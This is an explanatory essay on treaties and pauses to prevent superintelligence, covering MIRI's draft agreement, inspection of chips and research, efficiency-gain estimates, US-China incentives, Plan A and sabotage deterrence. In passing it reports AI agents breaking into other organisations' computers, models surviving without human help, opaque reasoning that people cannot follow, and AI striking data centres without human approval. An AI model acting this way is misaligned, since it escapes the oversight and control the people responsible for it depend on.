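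The safeguards on attacks are weaker than they look. Each member would decide for itself whether it had credible evidence, and the council would review an attack only afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined, which the promise not to retaliate would not bind.

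Time pressure would make mistakes more likely. On the paper's assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If a government expelled the inspectors and started training, its rivals might feel unable to wait five of those days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would destroy existing chips and close the factories. A government that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving plenty of time for diplomacy. They rejected this plan because the world would lose the use of today's AI, and accepted a shorter warning instead.

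The precedents they cite include Stuxnet, a computer virus that reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These are not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China, Russia and the United States do. A government under attack might not believe that the strikes were aimed only at its chips.

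Barnett and Scher rated the danger of war as high in a world where great powers restrain each other by threatening sabotage, and the agreement keeps that threat as a last resort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that governments afraid of superintelligence may attack whether or not a treaty mentions force, and that the agreement would give them other things to try first. This is a good argument for inspections and deadlines but a less convincing one for authorising force in advance, especially while an accused power can veto the inspection that might have cleared it.

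### How the agreement would end

The draft has no end date, and either power could block the council from relaxing its restrictions. Its authors leave open the details of how the restrictions might end, but suggest that this could happen once alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success, experts agreed that the methods worked, governments could control misuse, and the world had a jointly monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously.

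This gap is common in other treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None sets out the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty could end, though most do have rules for a country that wants to leave early. The lack of end conditions is less of a problem for a treaty on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, than for one that asks countries to postpone AI and enjoy its benefits later.

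Finke compares several conditions for ending the ban. A fixed date is easy to check but has no connection with how dangerous AI is, and companies could spend the last months preparing to start again. Governments could instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents. But a good record with restricted models would prove little about stronger ones, and somebody who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety is closest to what matters, but it is hard to define. In one possible test, paid attackers would have a fixed time to make a capable model produce harmful output. In another, researchers would have to explain the model's output fully in terms of concepts people understand. Finke doesn't think either test would be enough by itself.

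He recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, and would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

A deadlock between the United States and China would keep the ban in place under MIRI's draft, possibly for decades, but would end it under Finke's unless the members could at least agree on an extension. A government that doubts the danger would therefore find Finke's version much easier to sign. Someone who believes, as Barnett and Scher do, that alignment may take decades would worry that Finke's ban could lapse after five years with the problem unsolved.

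Finke's proposal and MIRI's draft also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making more. It could still face Protective Actions after it left.

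A great power that had decided to leave would probably refuse to disarm first. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty had forbidden. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and sanctions have not made it give up its nuclear weapons. The longer notice period would still give useful warning, since a government that announced its departure and kept its chips would reveal its intentions.

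An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), is simpler and in one respect much harsher. It sets the same cap of 10²⁴ operations, with national regulation starting at 10²¹, but it bans possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them. It would therefore have outlawed GPT-4, which millions of people were already using. The treaty would come into force once any two countries ratified it, even if neither was the United States or China. Countries would report their large concentrations of chips, but the treaty leaves the inspection agency and its powers to later negotiations. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Members could leave with six months' notice. MIRI's draft is more useful to a negotiator because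 it works out the inspections, which are the hardest part.

### Would it be enough, and would anyone sign?

Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but they said the political will did not exist.

The draft lets data centres run existing models. The drafters thought this was fairly safe because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. They warned that if models became able to automate a substantial part of that research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, which would be more intrusive and might be impossible to check.

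That may already have happened. In November 2026, METR roughly estimated that the use of AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration of progress at Anthropic. A secret project could therefore use existing models to find better training methods in a declared data centre where inspectors were looking only for large training runs. Slow links between chips would not prevent this, because the models would only be answering questions. Governments could inspect the questions, which would expose a great deal of private information, or switch off the most capable models, which would take away much of what the agreement is supposed to preserve. The original claim was plausible for 2025 but is considerably weaker now, although the cap could still delay a project that needed enormous amounts of compute.

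The political claim needs less revision. President Trump has told the United Nations that he rejects international control of AI, and Amodei, who wants to slow development, calls a pause infeasible. Governments would also have to accept serious drawbacks to approve the agreement. The paper proposing it acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets, and that a system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. It argues that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence in private hands might leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology.

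MIRI responds to the lack of political will by arguing that support for many policies looks hopeless until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. In 2026, agents from two leading companies broke into the computers of other organisations, including a government, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. The incidents were frightening but did little lasting damage, and they were evidently not enough to produce a binding limit in America, let alone a treaty. A worse incident might be enough, but nobody can count on the world being able to recover from it.

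Waiting for such a moment also has a drawback, because companies install more chips every month and models become more useful for research. MIRI therefore suggests a series of smaller steps. The United States and China could first promise not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, and each could start tracking chips at home. Later they could set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. Then they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together.

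A government could take the early steps without believing that AI threatens everyone's life. For example, knowing where the chips are would help it enforce export controls and catch smugglers. Scher and Thiergart add that effective verification has helped bring about international agreements before, and that work on guard processors and trusted data centres has to begin years before anyone needs them.

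## Banning research itself

A cap on training limits how much computing a developer can use, but not how capable the resulting model is, because researchers keep finding better designs, data and training methods that let a smaller run do what once took a larger one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or slightly worse, took 30.8 million on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if the true one were three times as high, V3 would have needed less than a third of Llama's chip time.

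MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training, although Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They fear that steady improvement in algorithms would make the cap on training compute useless, and that a breakthrough could do so with little warning. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved about as much computing as two average years of algorithmic progress. An entirely different kind of AI might need little computing from the start.

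### How fast a cap loses its effect

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The usual estimate is about threefold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well a model predicts text. It fitted a formula relating each model's score to its size, training data and date, and found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months. The paper covers only pre-training. Its conference version puts the halving time anywhere from 2 to 22 months, which means a yearly gain of between 1.5 and 64 times.

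*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later estimated that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. It assumed that C = k ln F + b, where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, b is the quality of the methods and data, and k is how much ability rises with each unit of ln F. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, which depends on only four models per generation. Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range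 runs from 1 to 50.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, one of the treaty's drafters, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For each of several levels, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least computing so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across the levels was 16, and an average using weights he chose himself was 57, which he rounds to 60. Results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, which a critic commenting on the full post took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also warned that developers increasingly train models to do well on the kind of tests used to measure ability, but agreed that an estimate of 3 was too low and predicted a thirteenfold drop over the following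 year at one level. Scher's overall expectation was about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast others can cheaply reproduce an ability that some model already has. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because of distillation. Fast catch-up makes it harder to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it does not by itself produce abilities that no model has had.

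Anson Ho, who led the two earlier studies, reviews all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guesses that the true gain is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and concedes that the growth rate in one of his papers may be up to nine times too high. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate of several times a year.

Even at the low estimates, efficiency gains compound quickly. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations and the cap stays the same for two years. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, they will be 9 times as efficient at the end of that period. If they become 6 times as efficient each year, they will be 36 times as efficient, and a legal run could match one that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations when the treaty began, well over the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵.

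| Gain each year | Gain in two years | Size of the old run that a legal run could match | Cap needed to keep ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 36 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 16 times | 256 times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

In the last two rows, the cap would have to fall below 10²² operations, and developers would not have to report runs that small under MIRI's draft. Limits on hardware would have to tighten too. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years 16 chips could do the work of 144, so inspectors would have to look for groups of two chips to get the same protection. Chips also get cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before.

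### Why a ban would slow the gains

These rates come from a period when companies spent freely on research and trained ever larger models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest models grew about fivefold each year. This growth probably explains part of the measured efficiency gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale, from about 6 times the efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, much of the progress came from using a few good ideas at larger scales, and a cap would stop that scaling. Their experiments were small, however, and they had to extrapolate far to reach the size of modern models.

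A research ban would slow progress in other ways too. Companies would have no new large models to distil and less reason to spend billions on better training data. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the recent improvement. Many researchers would leave the field. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalising frontier research would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

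If a ban left a tenth of the research effort and progress slowed in proportion, a yearly gain of 6 times would fall to 6^0.1, or about 1.2 times. Over two years, the gain would be about 1.4 times instead of 36. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because those who continued might include some of the most able researchers, perhaps with government support.

A cap on computing would not stop AI research by itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that developers could have made half of them with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100 chips. MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16 H100 chips without monitoring.

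### What inspectors would look for

Scher's 2026 paper covers how governments could check for forbidden research, but not exactly what they should forbid. MIRI's draft distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which people may do under monitoring. The ban would mainly cover work to make general-purpose AI more capable. It would also cover work that undermines inspections, such as methods for training one model across many small, scattered groups of chips, and might cover the design of better AI chips. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling existing models, but inspectors would watch them closely because these companies have the skills and equipment to break the rules.

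A research ban is harder to check because some research needs little computing power. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight H100 chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

More encouragingly, perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, few enough for governments to keep track of. The figure depends on who is counted. The leading companies have only thousands of technical staff, while all software engineers and chip company employees together number tens of millions.

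Automation could remove this advantage. A secret project whose AI systems did the research would need chips and a capable model but few experts, and inspectors cannot interview copies of a model if they do not know those copies exist. However, Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Overall, automation probably makes a ban much harder to check. Automation may also be well under way, given METR's findings at Anthropic.

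Scher lists 28 measures in four groups. He orders each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, without giving scores.

| What the measures cover | Number | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Safe channels and rewards for whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Known companies and researchers | 12 | AI programs that check code for banned work | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
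| Known chips | 5 | Checking that training runs use no new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| The spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research | Keeping existing methods and data secret |

To find secret projects, he would rely mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Rewards can help, and he cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, he prefers automatic checks of their code and of what people ask their models to do.

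Checking training runs for new methods could also limit the damage from research that inspectors missed. A secret laboratory might discover a better method using only a few chips, but it would want a large data centre to make full use of it. Inspectors there might recognise that the method was new. The checks would not help if the laboratory had enough chips of its own, and Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem.

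Some of the other measures are doubtful. Scientists have not shown that lie detectors reliably identify dishonest employees. Restricting chips to approved models would resemble copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Governments could start using whistleblower schemes and interviews fairly soon, while most checks on chips need years of research. Scher says he is unsure how easy the whole task would be.

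### Life under inspection

Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants a medical model to learn from fewer scans. The method might also improve general-purpose models, so the authorities treat her project as controlled research. Under the measures Scher describes, the researcher would register her plan before starting. Software would monitor her work computer, and an AI program would read her code and experiment records and report possible violations to inspectors without revealing trade secrets. The authorities would review her results before she could publish them. They might also interview her occasionally, perhaps with an official from her own country present.

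Under the strictest version of a ban, an AI researcher would work in a secure room without her phone. A stranger who offered her a job on a secret project might be an undercover investigator.

Her company could have inspectors in the building full-time, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978. It would keep records of meetings, code changes and chip use. Employees from several divisions would regularly sign statements that they knew of no banned research, much as chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. Outside testers would look for models that had improved without explanation. Anthropic already lets METR's staff work inside the company, but these inspectors would represent an international authority, and the company could not ask them to leave.

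Scher also proposes international search warrants, possibly with no right of refusal. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice. That rule is stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, which would let either the United States or China veto an inspection. No member has ever demanded such an inspection under the convention, though, so nobody knows whether a great power would allow one.

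### How governments could lose the option

Governments that do not want a ban today might want one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes 15 developments that could make a ban much harder or impossible by then, and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training methods keep improving; a new kind of AI needs far less computing; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; a released model can survive without human help |
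| Difficult | Existing chips spread too widely to track; more factories learn to make them; people learn to train models across scattered chips; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between countries changes |
| Possible | Owners learn to fool the monitors on their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments are unwilling to punish violations |

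The most important of these is the creation of a dangerous model. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have to control far smaller groups of chips than before. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the developer could not prove to a rival country that every copy was gone. The weights might take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

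Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful one. A system that had never hurt anyone and was mainly good at AI research could therefore end the chance of an easy ban.

Nobody knows how widely chips can spread, or how good at research a model can become, before it is too late. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare now:

- They should find existing chips, put location checks in new ones, and encourage small buyers to rent computing remotely instead of owning it.
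- They should keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places by controlling exports of the machines it needs.
- They should pay for research on ways to tell what chips are doing.
- They should make AI companies report new capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who speak out.
- They should begin sharing information with rivals, such as the locations of large data centres.

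Most of these measures are less disruptive than a halt. But encouraging small buyers to rent would give more power to the few companies that own large data centres.

A bigger weakness is that none of the five steps slows research. Barnett himself thinks that improvements in training methods are almost impossible to reverse, and that any halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. If methods improve sixfold each year, a government that spends three years learning to track chips will then have to find groups about 216 times smaller to get the same protection. His programme therefore only delays the point at which a ban becomes impossible.

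If nobody can recognise the point of no return, it may already have passed, or it may be decades away. This uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions with few downsides, but a weaker reason to immediately take ones with serious downsides.

### The case against a research ban

The oldest objection, which James Hughes raised in the debate over relinquishment, is that nobody can separate safe AI research from dangerous research. The medical researcher's project is an example, since a method that lets models learn from fewer scans might also let them learn from less text. Training data is an even harder case. If better data explains much of recent progress, a complete ban would have to cover some ways of collecting, cleaning and writing data, which people also do for many kinds of harmless models. Scher suggests crude limits, such as capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data.

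Supporters of a ban reply that regulators do not need to separate dangerous research from safe research perfectly. They could allow known methods, exempt narrow uses, and review doubtful projects individually, as American officials now do with risky biology research. These rules would probably be enforceable, but more cautious reviewers would block more useful work. Reviewers would also make mistakes, because the effects of research are hard to predict.

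A ban could also harm safety research, because some of it makes models more capable. Safety researchers would be limited to existing models and small new ones. These might eventually be too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, which was Amodei's complaint about the models of 2023. A ban would also prevent companies from using advanced AI to automate alignment research, as some hope to do.

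Scher and colleagues answer that this plan requires early advanced systems to be already aligned or safely controllable, and that nobody can be confident of either. They have a point, since researchers can still learn a lot from existing models. But some problems may appear only in stronger systems, and the draft offers no clear way to study those problems before the halt ends. If alignment cannot be solved without stronger systems, the halt might never meet its own conditions for ending.

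Many scientists will object most strongly to the loss of freedom of inquiry, since they would need permission to pursue certain questions and publish the answers. Scher points to American precedents. The law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, and the government can stop the publication of patents that threaten national security. But these rules apply mostly to weapons and to inventions that pose a specific security risk, whereas AI researchers often share their work openly and most of its uses are peaceful. MIRI's limits might last for decades, and nobody has yet listed what they would cover, while the biologists of 1974 gave up two named kinds of experiment for a few months. MIRI's researchers say the restrictions would be narrow, but nobody can judge that without a list.

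Governments might also use monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, as Scher accepts. Even honest officials would suspect many innocent people. Suppose 30 of 30,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a screening program catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 29 guilty people and 300 innocent ones. If officials extended the same program to ten million software engineers, it would wrongly flag about 100,000.

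Scher proposes letting software do most of the checking and involving people only when it finds something suspicious, which would protect privacy but not prevent false alarms. Scher and colleagues also argue that, without limits on research, better methods would eventually make home computers dangerous, and governments would have to monitor them or give up. They think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it worked. On this view, monitoring tens of thousands of specialists would make it unnecessary to monitor everyone else.

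This is the best reply to the objection, but it assumes that human specialists do the research. If publicly available models can do it, inspectors will have to screen ordinary users as well as specialists.

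## Whether the United States and China could hold a pause

Limits on training or research would achieve little if either the United States or China refused to follow them. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies are closest behind.

### The race objection

The most common objection to a pause is that whoever stops gives a rival the lead. This can worry even a government that fears superintelligence. If the United States stops but China continues, people could lose control of a Chinese system as easily as an American one. If China does keep control, it gains an enormous military advantage. If China stops too, the United States could win that advantage by secretly continuing. Each country therefore has a reason to continue whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

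Amodei has authoritarian states in mind when he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. These aims partly conflict. The controls protect the lead that lets American companies slow down, but China would have to cooperate while accepting that it stays behind.

People who favour a pause reply that neither country gains from a race that ends in loss of control. Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the leading powers could lose control of their own military systems in an arms race, which no nation wants. He points out that rivals reached agreement on nuclear weapons in the 1980s and that 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,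 has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

How well this answers the objection depends on what leaders believe. If both governments were certain that any superintelligence would escape control, neither would want to build one first. If they put the chance at 10%, they might still be tempted to try. The writer Richard Ngo thinks talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful idea, because nobody would win such a race. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has written a great deal about that race, told Lawfare that Ngo may be right.

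### The American lead

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and Kokotajlo puts the gap at about six. The gap may be larger if American companies don't release their best models.

The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Kokotajlo's group assumes that the United States would have 80% of the world's AI computing power when an agreement began, and China 8%. Export controls on chips are meant to preserve this gap. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can't run as many experiments or train models as large, so they should take longer to catch up. But Washington has loosened the controls in places. VOA reports that it licenses some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

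### Plan A

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research with disastrous results. In July 2026 the group published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's position is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if nobody intervened. Instead, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve under a shared ceiling, which they raise together until AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. They then pause until 2040. During the pause, millions of these expert-level systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres.

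The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might agree because it shares many of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, of which the group thinks they could find 98.5%. Those chips would go into data centres that both sides could audit. Companies would have to publish their research and training, but customers' conversations with finished models would stay private. Kokotajlo hopes this openness would let other countries catch up, so that no single company or government controlled the strongest AI.

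The plan sets an end date because the group thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The group estimates that a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might reach superintelligence after more than a decade of secret work. Chips and methods would also keep improving until small laboratories could train dangerous models.

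Kokotajlo compares Plan A with four alternatives. In Plan D, the United States races at full speed. In Plan C, it slows by a few months while staying ahead of China. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from stricter export controls to cyberattacks and air strikes. Plan S shuts development down by agreement. After the attack on Hugging Face, he raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered the one for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He also regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, because he now thinks serious American regulation would make a deal more likely.

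Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists among the main criticisms that America would never agree and that China would never agree. An American refusal is easier to imagine, because Plan A would give China access to the best American methods and shrink America's advantage in AI computing power from ten to one to less than two to one. By 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's AI computing power and China 20%.

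### How long could an agreement last?

Plan A would also fail if one country could cheat and pull ahead before the other responded. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much time the other country would have to respond. The paper is a single-author preprint from November. Gan used Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing, and says he checked everything it produced.

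His model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version, if the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months,

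where *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Call the gap 1, and suppose that *δ* is 0.13 and *a* is 0.034. The follower starts at a speed of 0.164 a month, which would close the gap in about six months if it lasted. But diffusion fades, so closing the gap takes about 12.

A country with a six-month lead could therefore pause alone for about a year before its rival overtook it. Gan tested several ways to lengthen the pause. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, added 1.3 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter added 1.5 months. Halving diffusion, as better security at American laboratories might do, added 2.9 months. That comparison depends on the model's estimate that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion.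 Nobody has measured that share.

Whether a pause by the leader alone would make the world safer depends on what happens when it finishes. Gan takes from the AI Futures Project a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single country develops AI at full speed. If the first country to finish can end the danger everywhere, a 12-month pause cuts the global risk from 80% to 29%. If the follower keeps developing AI anyway, the pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 94%, and the race objection looks very strong.

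Next, Gan supposes that both countries pause but each might secretly resume. He scores the outcomes for each country: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the rival does not respond in time, and 0.6 if it keeps pausing while the rival cheats. If inspectors catch the cheating early enough, the rival resumes too and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because the expected score from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or roughly 2.5, the same as if both pause.

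Inspectors cost more if they have to find a secret project quickly. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so inspectors have less time to find one as the pause goes on. In his model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. A follower that cheats a year into the pause can therefore do research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day, and can close the same gap in ability sooner.

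| Months into the pause | Months before a cheating follower catches up | Score for pausing, after paying for inspectors | Better than racing (1.00)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

In this example, the agreement can hold through month 18.9. After that, the burden of enough inspection to deter cheating would outweigh what either country gains from the pause, so both would rather race. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a great deal.

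| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, as far as the model goes |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

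Gan chose the cost of inspection himself and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so the figure of 18.9 months is an illustration, not a forecast. The agreement is even more fragile when he replaces his own risk figures with ones that match the AI Futures Project's scenario, and can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the early months, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable. If he lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the agreement fails almost immediately, because avoiding a race is worth less.

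The model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the main example, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only finishing first matters, this follower gains nothing by cheating. However, the 32% detection rate only makes cheating not worthwhile on average, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

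Gan's conclusion that the time to respond gets shorter as chips accumulate is more reliable than the date he calculates. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months his example allows, but Plan A projects that computing power will grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034, whereas Gan assumes a factor of four. Research capacity roughly triples over the 18.9 months in his example. By the same rule, it would take between three and nine years to triple at Plan A's rates, which might be long enough for the pause. But Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, and in Gan's model near equals have less time to respond, while if they were exactly equal, a country that cheated would take the lead on the first day.

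### Chips that pile up during a pause

Plan A slows the improvement of software but lets the world build enough chips for about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder stored in a city that is trying to keep out a fire. He worries that if the deal collapsed, AI systems could use all of them to improve themselves.

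He cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would speed up this self-improvement about fivefold. Kokotajlo guessed about threefold in the Lawfare interview. The difference matters, although both estimates are alarming. The table assumes the process would have taken a year with the original chips.

| When the deal collapses | Time needed if each tenfold increase gives 5 times the speed | Time needed if it gives 3 times the speed |
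|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 2 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| 2040 | About 14 hours | About 4.5 days |

The shortest estimates for such a jump are hard to believe. A reader replying to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that an experiment that takes a week still takes a week, however many chips a company owns. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI systems would have to avoid almost every such delay at once. But even a two-month jump would leave governments very little time, and a country that feared its rival would make one might cheat first. Companies could also immediately adopt methods that the agreement had made public but forbidden them to use.

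Plan A proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. American and Chinese officials would each hold switches that could disable the other's chips. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each side could easily seize the other's if somebody had tampered with the switches. If the deal collapsed, both countries would go back to roughly the computing power they had at the start. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and thinks that without it, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres and start a world war.

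Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation within days, or that a government could destroy the chips before the violator copied its weights elsewhere. He doubts most that anyone would order the chips destroyed. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. The same fear would discourage a government from enforcing the deal, because its own data centres would be destroyed next. To prevent quick rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since it would go back to having a tenth of America's computing power.

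These doubts are convincing, and Davidson's suggestion that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval shows how serious the problem is. His better suggestion is that the countries could stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. This would also slow Gan's clock, which runs because computing power grows. If the choice turned out to be wrong, governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them.

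The drawback is that better software is easier to steal than a data centre, so it could help secret projects. It may also be harder to understand, because more efficient models might reason in a form that people cannot follow, while developers with plenty of chips can build large models that reason in readable text. Davidson leans towards starting with software but is unsure, and he supports the basic idea of Plan A. He also worries about strengthening China, because a government that won decisively might become a worldwide dictatorship.

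### Deterrence by sabotage

If the two governments cannot agree to pause, fear of sabotage might restrain them instead. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a country saw a rival about to gain control of superintelligence, it would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, neither has much to gain from racing ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

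Mutual sabotage is attractive because it requires neither a signed agreement nor trust. Governments already spy on one another, and a data centre is a large, fragile target. Plan B on Kokotajlo's list is the one-sided version, in which the United States uses sabotage to protect its own lead, though China would presumably respond.

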